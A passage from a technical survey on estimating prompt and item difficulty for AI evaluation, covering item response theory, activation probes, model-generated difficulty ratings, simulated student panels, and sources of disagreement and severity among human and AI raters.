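Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much such conditions matter. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated tables of responses under three common IRT models. Because they had set the true values, they could check each estimate against them. They compared four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws many samples of plausible parameter values), variational inference (a faster approximation), and a neural estimator of the type that Zhou, Huang and colleagues use.

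Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical tools could become infeasible to run on large benchmarks. The tools that did scale could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. A developer with thousands of prompts and twenty models faces both problems, and switching tools won't solve them.

Refitting difficulties with one model left out is a weak test of whether a different set of models would produce the same difficulties, because nearly all the models stay the same. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted difficulties from 12 models, then refitted them 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The average correlation with the original difficulties was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. But even if every answer were an independent coin flip, the number of correct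 answers among 11 models would correlate with the number among all 12 at √(11/12), or about 0.96.

One solution is to train models to serve as test-takers. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, trained 1,000 small neural networks for each of two language tasks. They gave each network a different sample of the training data and corrupted some labels so that abilities would vary widely. The fitted difficulties correlated only moderately with those from 1,000 human workers (0.33 to 0.50, depending on the task and type of network), whereas two halves of the human data correlated at about 0.99. A large set of trained networks can give precise difficulty estimates, but those estimates may not hold for other test-takers, including people.

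### Why repeated queries don't add test-takers

Querying a developer's existing models takes less compute than training new ones. Takayama and Shimizu note that repeatedly querying a fixed model can reduce noise in its responses but doesn't add independent test-takers.

Suppose that a model's logit on an item is θ − b + e, where e is a quirk of that model on that item, perhaps because its training data included a similar problem. A thousand rollouts measure the total almost exactly, but they can't separate e from b. If quirks are typically about 1 logit, a difficulty estimate based on one model will be off by about 1 logit no matter how many rollouts the developer runs. Averaging over 17 unrelated models reduces this error to about 0.24. If an analyst enters the thousand rollouts as a thousand test-takers, the software may report a standard error of about 0.06, which is far too small.

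With only one model, IRT adds no information, because the fitted difficulties are just that model's pass rates converted to logits with the sign reversed.

### Using answer probabilities

A different way to get more from each model is to record how likely it was to choose the correct answer, as well as whether it did. On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to each option. Takayama and Shimizu rescale these to add up to 1 and use the probability of the correct option, q, as a fractional response between 0 and 1. Each response adds

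q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

to the quantity that the fit maximises, where P is the two-parameter model's prediction. If q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary formula for a right or wrong answer. One fit can therefore combine models that reveal their probabilities with models that give only answers.

Probabilities help because they vary less than single answers. If the predicted value is 70%, right-or-wrong scores have a standard deviation of 0.46. For probability responses, Takayama and Shimizu's simulations used a standard deviation of about 0.10, based loosely on earlier measurements. They simulated 100 items, with five repeats of each response, and ran every condition 100 times. When they started with 100 models with right-or-wrong scores, adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the uncertainty in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong scores. When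 they started with probability responses instead, adding a modest number of models with right-or-wrong scores made the item estimates less precise, because the fit gave the noisier data equal weight.

These simulations favour the method because they assume that each model's expected response follows the curve exactly and that both kinds of response have the same average. The second assumption failed on real data. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results for 6,544 model entries, of which 6,465 had only probabilities, 57 had only right-or-wrong scores, and 22 had both. For those 22, the right-or-wrong scores tended to imply higher ability. A model that assigns 60% probability to the correct option contributes 0.6 as a probability, but it scores 1 if it always picks its most probable option.

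The MMLU fit also shows that some items can lack a usable difficulty even with thousands of test-takers. Of the 14,042 questions, 3,697 had an estimated discrimination of zero. Performance on these questions didn't rise with estimated ability, so their difficulty is undefined. They included 667 of the 1,534 professional law questions.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of models' cultural knowledge in local languages, is less favourable to using probabilities. Right-or-wrong scoring predicted held-out responses better than probability scoring under both fitting methods tested, probably because the option probabilities were noisy. Many current models also reason at length before answering, so they have no simple next-word probability for the correct option, and others don't reveal probabilities to outside users. For these models, a developer can estimate the fraction of correct answers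 from repeated rollouts, but this takes much more compute.

### Seventeen models as graders

IRT can also measure how hard a response is to judge, by treating the graders as test-takers and each response as an item. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 17 open-weight models that graded students' short answers to science questions in two datasets, SciEntsBank and Beetle. Each model saw the question, a reference answer and the student's response, and chose one of five labels, such as "contradictory" or "partially correct". The model's choice counted as correct if it matched the human experts' label.

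Cong and colleagues used the Rasch model with an extra term that allows a grader to do unusually well or badly on all the responses to one question, which partly accounts for the dependence among those responses. They decided against the two-parameter model because each response would have needed its own discrimination parameter, estimated from only 17 verdicts.

They checked the estimates in two ways. First, they simulated new verdicts from the fitted model, refitted the model to those verdicts, and compared the new estimates with the original ones. The correlation was above 0.99 for grader ability and about 0.90 for response difficulty. The typical error in difficulty was 0.5 logits, close to the floor of 2/√N for N = 17 graders.

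The second check is harder to pass because, unlike the leave-one-out check, it would give a correlation near zero if the verdicts were coin flips. They split the graders at random into two halves, estimated the difficulty of every response from each half separately, and repeated this ten times. The average correlation between halves was 0.79, compared with more than 0.99 for ability when they split the responses instead. Abilities are more stable because each one is estimated from a large number of responses, whereas each half of the graders supplies only eight or nine verdicts per response. The standard Spearman-Brown formula suggests that difficulty estimates from two full panels of 17 similar models would correlate at about 0.88. Such estimates are good enough to sort responses into broad bands of difficulty, but too noisy to rank responses of similar difficulty.

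A model's published ability and a response's difficulty can be used to predict how likely the model is to grade that response correctly. Gemma-3-12B has an ability of 0.81 on SciEntsBank. For responses with b = 1.5, the Rasch formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(0.69)), so it should grade about 33% of them correctly. Llama-3.2-1B, with an ability of −1.05, should grade about 7% correctly. Both figures may be too high, because Cong and colleagues set both the average ability and the average difficulty to zero, although setting one is enough to fix the scale, and the 17 models averaged only 40% accuracy.

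There may also be more than one kind of grading ability. On SciEntsBank, Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate overall than OpenChat-3.5 (51% to 45%), but on the hardest fifth of responses it got only 4% right, while OpenChat-3.5 got 16%. A plain Rasch model would not predict this reversal, because it gives the abler grader a better chance at every level of difficulty.

Cong and colleagues suggest sending difficult responses to human reviewers and letting models grade the rest. But they could measure difficulty only because experts had already labelled every response, so a developer would first need a way to predict a new response's difficulty, b, from its text. The estimates also describe what is hard for these 17 models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and human graders may struggle with different responses. Measuring difficulty for people requires human verdicts, which can be analysed with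 many-facet models that add a term for each rater's severity. A response also gets a high b whenever nearly all 17 models disagree with the expert label, whether the response is hard to grade or the label is wrong.

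## Predicting difficulty before any model has tried the prompt

Pass rates and item response theory both require scored attempts, which a new prompt doesn't have. A developer can still estimate the prompt's difficulty from its text or from a model's internal activations as the model reads it. The developer can also ask a model to rate the prompt's difficulty or to imitate weaker test-takers.

| Method | What the developer needs first | Work for each new prompt |
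|---|---|---|
| Predict from the text | Many prompts with calibrated difficulties | Convert the text to numbers once |
| Probe a model's activations | Hundreds of prompts with known difficulties or pass rates | Run the model over the prompt without generating a response |
| Ask for a rating | Nothing, though some known difficulties help to correct the scale | One short response |
| Simulate test-takers | A description of the test-takers | Dozens or hundreds of simulated answers, plus the correct answer |

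### Fitting a predictor to the text

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, call their text-based method amortized calibration because it spreads the work of one calibration over every later question. The language model Llama-3-8B converts each question and a short description of its dataset into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers reflecting the text's meaning. The predicted difficulty is a weighted sum of those numbers. Truong and colleagues substituted this sum for b in the Rasch formula and chose the weights that best fit the results of 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets.

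The accuracy measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. An ordinary Rasch fit scored 0.83 on held-out responses. Across the 22 datasets, fits with predicted difficulties came close to ordinary fits on both training and test data.

Calibrating a new question takes much less work because it needs one embedding instead of answers from many models (the team dropped questions that fewer than 30 models had tried). The paper also reports that tests can be 53% shorter on average and up to 86% shorter, but this reduction comes from adaptive testing, which matches each question to the test-taker's estimated ability, and not from the predictor alone.

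Truong and colleagues also trained a model to write questions at a requested difficulty. On test requests, the questions' predicted difficulty missed the target by an average of 0.15 logits. These predictions came from the same predictor that had rewarded the model during training, so the small error shows that the model learned to write questions the predictor rates close to the target. It is weaker evidence about how hard the questions really are.

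Text predictors work much less well on an unfamiliar kind of question. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) fitted a related predictor, which allows each model several abilities, to 11 benchmarks from the same collection. It ranked questions well by how likely a given model was to solve them when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, but the ranking was often close to chance when they came from different benchmarks. Even these results may overstate how well the method works, because they are the 90th percentile across models, meaning about nine in ten models did no better than the reported figure.

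A developer can therefore use a text predictor on new prompts from a source that is already calibrated. For prompts from a new source, calibrating a sample first is safer.

### Reading difficulty from activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict some property of the prompt. The text predictor also uses a weighted sum, but a probe's inputs can come from the model that will attempt the prompt, so they may reflect what is hard for that model.

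Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted probes to 60 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used three sets of problems that already had difficulty scores:

- AMC, a series of American mathematics contests for secondary school students, with scores based on students' results.
- Codeforces, a programming contest site, with scores based on human contestants' results.
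- GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with scores based on how other language models did.

The researchers drew 500 problems from each mathematics set. They fitted the probe on 80% of them and tested it on the rest, rotating through five such splits. They repeated this for every layer and for several token positions at the end of the prompt, then kept the best probe for each model.

Lugoloobi and Russell scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated. The best probe reached 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. The lowest result for any model was 0.82 on AMC and 0.37 on GSM8K. Larger models did only slightly better. On the curve they fitted to the AMC results, a tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the gap to perfect correlation by about 10%.

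They also shifted the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model along the probe's direction while it generated responses. Shifting toward "easy" raised its accuracy on a 500-problem test, shortened its responses and made it write more Python code. Shifting toward "hard" mostly lowered accuracy. The direction clearly affects behaviour, but the accuracy gain may come from the extra code, or from fewer responses that repeat one word until they hit the length limit, rather than from a change in the model's internal estimate of difficulty.

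Next, they trained the same model with a variant of GRPO, which raised its accuracy on that test from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%, and fitted new probes after every training step. The AMC probe stayed stable or improved, while the GSM8K probe weakened, by as much as half in the early and middle layers. After removing the overall trend across training, they found that accuracy tended to be higher at steps where the AMC probe was stronger and lower at steps where the GSM8K probe was stronger. They concluded that human difficulty labels provide a stable signal that reinforcement learning amplifies, while labels derived from models become misaligned as models improve.

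### Human and model labels on the same problems

If that conclusion is right, it is a reason to collect difficulty scores based on people's results. But AMC and GSM8K differ in their problems as well as their labels. Contest problems cover many topics and a wide range of difficulty, which makes them easier to rank than short grade-school problems. The GSM8K scores are also based on other models' results, so as the 1.5-billion-parameter model learns, its activations may stop tracking what those models found hard, without the labels getting any worse. The training result comes from a single run, in which each checkpoint is nearly a copy of the one before, so the reported significance (p < 0.001 for AMC) overstates the evidence.

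*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by predicting both kinds of difficulty for the same AMC problems. The table gives the range of rank correlations across two Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Target | Linear probe | Word frequencies | Problem length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.83–0.87 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.15 |
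| The model's own pass rate | 0.40–0.64 | 0.25–0.47 | 0.19–0.30 |

Difficulty for students is still easier to predict, so the choice of dataset doesn't explain the whole gap. Noise explains some of it, since the pass rates for GPT-OSS-20B come from only five rollouts per problem. But the Qwen models had 50, and their probes still reached only 0.64 for pass rate, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for student difficulty.

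The word-frequency column makes the high figures for student difficulty less impressive. A simple model that uses only the words in a problem achieves most of the probe's correlation, presumably because some topics are harder for students than others. The probe adds 0.09 to 0.15 to that correlation. It adds 0.15 to 0.19 for the language model's own pass rate, so the activations are at least as useful there.

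At every level of reasoning effort, probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own successes predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did. A developer who wants to find prompts that a model will fail is therefore better off training the probe on that model's results, even though the correlation looks worse than it does with labels that are easier to predict.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the majority answer among five rollouts would be correct. These predictions are useful for oversight because they help identify which majority-answer pseudo-labels are wrong. As reasoning effort rose from low to high, GPT-OSS-20B's majority answers on mathematics improved from 87% to 92% correct, but the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached an AUC of 0.76 at high effort.

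These scores can be converted into error rates by assuming that the probe's outputs for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width. At low effort, the majority answer would then be wrong on about 45% of the probe's riskiest tenth of problems, compared with 13% of all problems. At high effort, it would be wrong on about 16% of the linear probe's riskiest tenth, compared with 8% of all problems. Checking the flagged problems would therefore find errors about three times as fast as random checking at low effort, and about twice as fast at high effort.

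A developer with 10,000 unanswered problems and money for 500 answers could buy answers to 300 random problems, train a probe to predict whether the model's majority answer is right, and spend the other 200 on problems where the probe expects it to be wrong. The 300 should come from the same pool as the rest, because text predictors transfer poorly between benchmarks. If the model is nearly always right, though, the probe will have few mistakes to learn from.

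### Asking a model for a rating

A much simpler method is to ask a model how hard a prompt is. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers and compared the models' difficulty ratings with students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Stronger models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44.

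The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. This limits the benefit of averaging several models' ratings, because averaging cancels errors that differ between models but keeps the ones they share. It also means a developer can't treat agreement among models as a sign that their ratings are right.

Stronger models tend to rate too many questions as easy. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, labelled 92% of the medium questions as easy and fewer than 5% of the hard questions as hard. Its labels still had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true levels, so part of the problem is that its whole scale is shifted toward "easy".

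If a model's difficulty ratings are all too high or too low by a similar amount, a developer can correct them using a sample of questions with known difficulties. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) tried this on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, where ten models also underestimated difficulty. Adding a constant to every rating reduces the error but doesn't change how the questions are ranked. The rankings were poor, with rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.37 even with the best prompt for each model. Before correction, every model had a larger typical error than if every question had simply been rated at the average difficulty.

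Training on labelled questions helps somewhat. ConvBERT, a small text model that Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,000 labelled questions, scored 0.625 on a measure of agreement that penalises large errors most. The best prompted model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578. ConvBERT's advantage is small, since the test had only 217 questions and GPT-4.1 got slightly more labels exactly right (62% to 60%).

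The ratings are probably low because a model that solves almost every question makes few mistakes from which to judge what students find hard. Telling it to act like a weak student often doesn't help. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as low-ability students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

The ratings also only weakly predicted which questions the models themselves got wrong, with an average AUC of 0.56 (0.67 for GPT-5). Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't recognise their own limits. This is a harsh test of that ability, because the models saw the correct answer before rating each question and nobody asked them how likely they were to get it right.

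### Simulated classrooms

Simulation can work much better than direct rating. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national assessment of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. They prompted a model to answer each question as 300 different students, of whom 25% were below basic level, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced. They compared the share of simulated students who answered correctly with the share of real students who did, and fitted a Rasch model to the simulated answers.

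The simulations' correlations with real results were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. When the same team asked models directly what percentage of students would succeed, the correlations were near zero. This makes it less likely that the simulations work because the models memorised the published results, since a model that had memorised the percentages could have stated them.

The best figures come from averaging three Gemma models that the team picked because they had done best on these same questions. Averaging all ten models gave 0.72 to 0.74, a safer guide to what a developer could expect on new questions.

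Acquaye and colleagues found that models that were weaker at math often simulated students better. Gemma-2-9B solved 72% of the questions itself, and its simulations correlated with real results at 0.61 to 0.74. Qwen2.5-32B solved 93%, but its correlations were 0.51 to 0.62. This might happen because a strong model keeps giving the right answer whichever student it plays. If 80% of real students solve one question and 40% solve another, a strong model might produce 300 correct answers to the first and 298 to the second. A weaker model that struggles with the second question might produce 270 and 160, which clearly ranks the second as harder.

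However, being weaker at math doesn't by itself make a model better at simulating students. Llama-3-8B solved 81% of the questions, fewer than Qwen2.5-32B, but its simulations were worse, at 0.42 to 0.44. Among the Gemma models, Gemma 3 27B solved more questions than Gemma-2-9B and also simulated grade 8 students better. The pattern may depend as much on the model family as on mathematical ability.

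The simulated students aren't independent test-takers either, because one model plays them all. In grade 4, enlarging Gemma-2-9B's class from 50 students to 300 raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.69. Keeping the class at 50 but giving the students varied first names raised it to 0.72, and it's unclear why. The simulations also reproduced specific mistakes poorly. Their most popular wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31–47% of questions, and on a four-option question, picking a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time.

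More detailed instructions can make strong models much better at simulating weaker students. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated student a profile listing which of five fraction skills it had mastered, such as borrowing from a whole number. Unlike the instruction to act as a "weak student", a profile specifies which questions the model should get wrong. With a reasoning version of Gemini 3.0 Flash, the rank correlation with real difficulties rose from 0.24 without profiles to 0.86 with random combinations of skills. The same model without reasoning reached only 0.54, so in this case the version that was better at solving the questions was also better at simulating students.

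The correlation rose further, to 0.90, when the mix of skills matched that of real students. But Zhou and colleagues estimated that mix from 536 students' answers to the same questions, and a developer wouldn't have such answers for new questions. The test also had only 15 questions, so the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.95. Simulation is cheap, at 3 cents to $14 per 100 students depending on the model, but a developer would have to write a list of skills for every subject the prompts cover and would still need the correct answers to mark the simulated students' work.

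## How hard an item is for human raters to judge

The item a human rater judges is a response or pair of responses, together with the question the rater must answer about it. Raters' disagreement, errors, time taken and stated confidence can all indicate how hard an item is.

### What each signal misses

Disagreement is easy to collect because it needs only several ratings of the same item. Its simplest measure is the variance of the ratings, but variance can't show whether raters fall into opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, therefore propose an Opposition Index:

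2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid),

where P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters who chose the low end, the middle and the high end of the scale. Suppose six people rate a comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 and ratings of 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 both have a variance of 1.2. The index is 0 for the first set, because nobody chose the high end, and 1 for the second, which is the maximum.

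A developer can partly predict how much raters will disagree before hiring any. On three datasets of offensive language, the best text-based predictors had rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.45 with the actual variance in ratings. They often underestimated disagreement on the most divisive comments.

Disagreement's main weakness as a signal is that it misses errors raters share. If every rater overlooks the same faulty step in a proof, their verdicts have zero variance. Comparing verdicts with a trusted answer reveals such errors, but somebody has to supply that answer. For matters of preference, the trusted answer is often just the majority vote of an earlier group.

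Response time is informative because people usually choose faster when their preference is stronger. In the drift-diffusion model of this pattern, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option, which takes longer when the options are nearly equal. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) used this link to learn people's preferences between images more accurately than from their choices alone. But on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between language models' responses, *ResponseRank* (2025) got little from response times, probably because the rating procedure was complex. It did well with agreement between raters instead. A quick verdict can also come from a careless rater rather than an easy item. Developers who rely on standard preference datasets can't use response time at all, because these datasets don't record it (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with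 Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2026).

Stated confidence is easy to collect, but raters can be confident and wrong. With AI judges, it may carry no information. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) asked three models for their confidence, out of 100, in each mark they gave. Claude averaged 60, GPT 77 and Gemini 88, with little variation between assignments, and higher confidence never went with smaller errors. An AI judge's confidence also doesn't show which items people disagree on. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' confidence with the spread of five people's politeness ratings, and no rank correlation was stronger than 0.14.

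### Why raters disagree

Suppose two lawyers disagree about which of two contract summaries is better. One may have missed that a summary gives the wrong notice period, in which case more time to check would help. Or the instruction to "choose the better summary" may leave open whether a short summary is better than a complete one, which the developer can fix by rewriting the instruction. Or both lawyers may have read everything and understood the instruction, but one thinks a summary for a tenant should warn about harsh terms and the other thinks it should stay neutral. More time won't settle that disagreement. A new instruction to "always include warnings" would make their verdicts agree, but only because the developer had chosen one lawyer's values over the other's.

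*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 200 disputed comparisons and found that the causes included prompts with more than one valid reading, differing tastes in length and format, and disagreement about when a model should refuse. Causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, points out that people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways.

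It is easy to mistake one cause of rater disagreement for another. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of whether models' responses suit Arabic culture, reviewed the 50 responses that divided its raters most. One response, to a parent who asked at what age a daughter could live with her boyfriend, received ratings of 1, 1 and 5 out of 5. The study attributes this split to a rater's mistake, although it looks like a clash of values.

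Asking the same person to judge the same item twice can help separate these causes, because differences in values between people can't explain why one person's ratings change. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in two datasets with ratings out of 100. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 281 pairs of ratings each came from one person judging two prompts with the same meaning. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in about one pair in six.

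Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion about an item from people who form one on the spot. They suggest discarding or downweighting ratings from people with no opinion, and using better questions to reduce ratings based on opinions formed on the spot. When they sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater had contradicted an earlier score, they attributed 25 to having no opinion and 14 to forming one on the spot. All the inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, fell into the "no opinion" group, largely because they define that group by whether the content gives people anything to have an opinion about.

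Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts may not be better. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and a person who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent even without reading carefully.

Repeated ratings also don't show whether raters understand the instruction differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "kind", both will give stable ratings, even when they disagree with each other. To check for this, a developer can ask raters to explain their verdicts, or rewrite the instruction and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

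### Strict and lenient raters

Raters can agree about which responses are better and still give different scores, because some are stricter than others. The many-facet Rasch model accounts for this by extending the Rasch model to ratings. If P_k is the probability that rater j gives response n a rating of k on question i, then

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

The left side is the log-odds of choosing a rating over the one just below it. The terms on the right are:

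- θ_n, how much of the quality being rated the response has;
- δ_i, how hard it is for a response to score highly on that question;
- α_j, the rater's severity;
- τ_k, how hard it is to move up to rating k from the rating below.

In this invented example, four people rate responses for clarity from 1 to 5. The steps up to ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5 have τ values of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the question has δ = 0. Raters A and B are typical, with α = 0, while C and D are strict, with α = 4.

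An ordinary response has θ = 2. A and B are most likely to give it a 4, because their log-odds are 2 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 1 for giving a 4 rather than a 3 and −1 for a 5 rather than a 4. C and D are most likely to give it a 2, because their log-odds are 2 − 0 − 4 + 3 = 1 for giving a 2 rather than a 1 and −1 for a 3 rather than a 2.

| | A (typical) | B (typical) | C (strict) | D (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
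| Ordinary response | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Contentious response | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Both rows have the same average, the same variance and an Opposition Index of 1, so the two responses look equally divisive from the scores alone. Differences in severity can explain the first row, because every rating in it is the one that the many-facet model makes most likely, and if all four raters had been typical, the most likely rating from each would have been a 4. They can't explain the second row, where A and B are equally severe and still differ by two points, so the second response is the one that deserves a closer look.

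To estimate each rater's severity, the developer needs to know who gave each rating, and the raters need to have judged some of the same responses. Otherwise, low scores could come from either a strict rater or poor responses. Severity matters much less when raters compare two responses, because a strict rater is equally strict with both, so α cancels out.

In a fitted model, different scores from strict and lenient raters don't indicate poor work. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that each rater's consistency is what matters, and that close agreement between raters may only reflect a shared bias.

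The basic model assumes that a rater is equally strict with every response. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this potentially unrealistic and questions the assumption that strictness doesn't depend on the order in which a rater sees the responses. Raters' standards can also change over time.

### People and AI judges on one scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the many-facet model to compare language models with people. Their data came from a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine language models on that scale. A "severe" rater here needs more convincing that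 a comment is hateful.

All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

A developer can't correct for this by shifting each model's scores by a constant, because a model's severity depended on the question. The models were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" to a comment than their overall severity predicted, but mostly less likely to rate it as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. For four of the less capable models, asking the ten questions in reverse order also cut the odds of choosing the next more hateful rating by 24% to 46%.

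The study also shows that agreement doesn't guarantee a working rating scale. The models agreed well on the violence question, scoring 0.76 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet when Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the models' ratings alone, the τ values for that question were out of order. If it takes less to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neutral" to "agree", then "agree" is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. The usual fix is to merge neighbouring ratings.

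### Crowdworkers and experts

Disagreement also depends on which raters the developer hires. For the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so their "majority" verdict often depends on how the analyst breaks ties. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, the experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all pairs. To avoid this problem, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

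Under the tie-breaking rule used for this check, the groups' verdicts differed on 48% of pairs from models of similar quality and 51% of pairs from models far apart in quality. Focusing on closely matched models would therefore not have helped a developer find the disputed pairs in this check.

These figures don't show that expertise caused the differences. Suppose every rater, expert or not, independently has a 75% chance of preferring response A. Two pairs of raters would pick opposite winners in 18% of the cases where both pairs are unanimous. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need a second pair of experts to judge the same items and see how often the two expert pairs disagree.

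Most of the disagreement disappears in averages. The crowdworkers' and experts' verdicts ranked the six models in the same order, though this was partly luck. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, and one pair of adjacent models was only 0.8 points apart. When Jha resampled the data, the two rankings differed 28% of the time. With more models spread over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance of a difference rises to 86% for ten models and more than 99.9% for twenty.

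Jha suspects that the choice of raters affects reward models more than it affects rankings, because reward models learn from individual verdicts, but didn't test this. The choice does affect how good an AI judge looks. Three AI judges each agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts.

Few datasets allow such comparisons. Jha tried two others, but in PRISM only one person had judged each conversation, and HelpSteer2 contained combined scores with no record of who gave them. A developer who wants to study raters later has to keep every individual rating.

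### When raters agree and are wrong

Experts and crowdworkers can be compared when both understand the item. If none of them understand it, they may agree because they rely on the same misleading cues. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people's overall scores for responses gave too little weight to factual errors and contradictions. First impressions of the whole response also seemed to sway raters who were asked to mark specific errors.

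An AI's own answer can be a strong cue. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people judged difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its initial answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then gave final answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's initial answer every time. Half the participants had also read the AI's arguments for both options. Their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

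Some people caught the AI's mistakes by questioning it until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this may not work on a more capable model whose wrong answers are consistent.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Its 106 participants were freelancers who each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They were 74% accurate, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions suggested by the AI. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from the AI.

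Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed a minor claim in the AI's explanation may have taken this as support for its conclusion. The questions may also have been hard enough to mislead people without this bias, since ten people who did the same research without seeing an AI answer were only 73% accurate.

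More time therefore helps with a hard judgement only if the rater knows enough to recognise a mistake. If every rater had accepted the AI's answers, they would have agreed on every question and all been wrong on a quarter of them. The questions they got wrong would still have scored as the easiest possible on the disagreement measure.

### Making the judgement smaller

One remedy is to split a long response into claims that are easier to check. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to break each response into short statements. The interface fades the less relevant statements and links similar ones across the two responses being compared.

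In a test with 160 people, raters picked the better response 66.3% of the time with the interface and 61.6% without it. They took 18 seconds longer on average when using it. The gain rose to 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues excluded people who said they were fully certain. The interface suits factual comparisons better than judgements of tone or style, which depend on the text as a whole.

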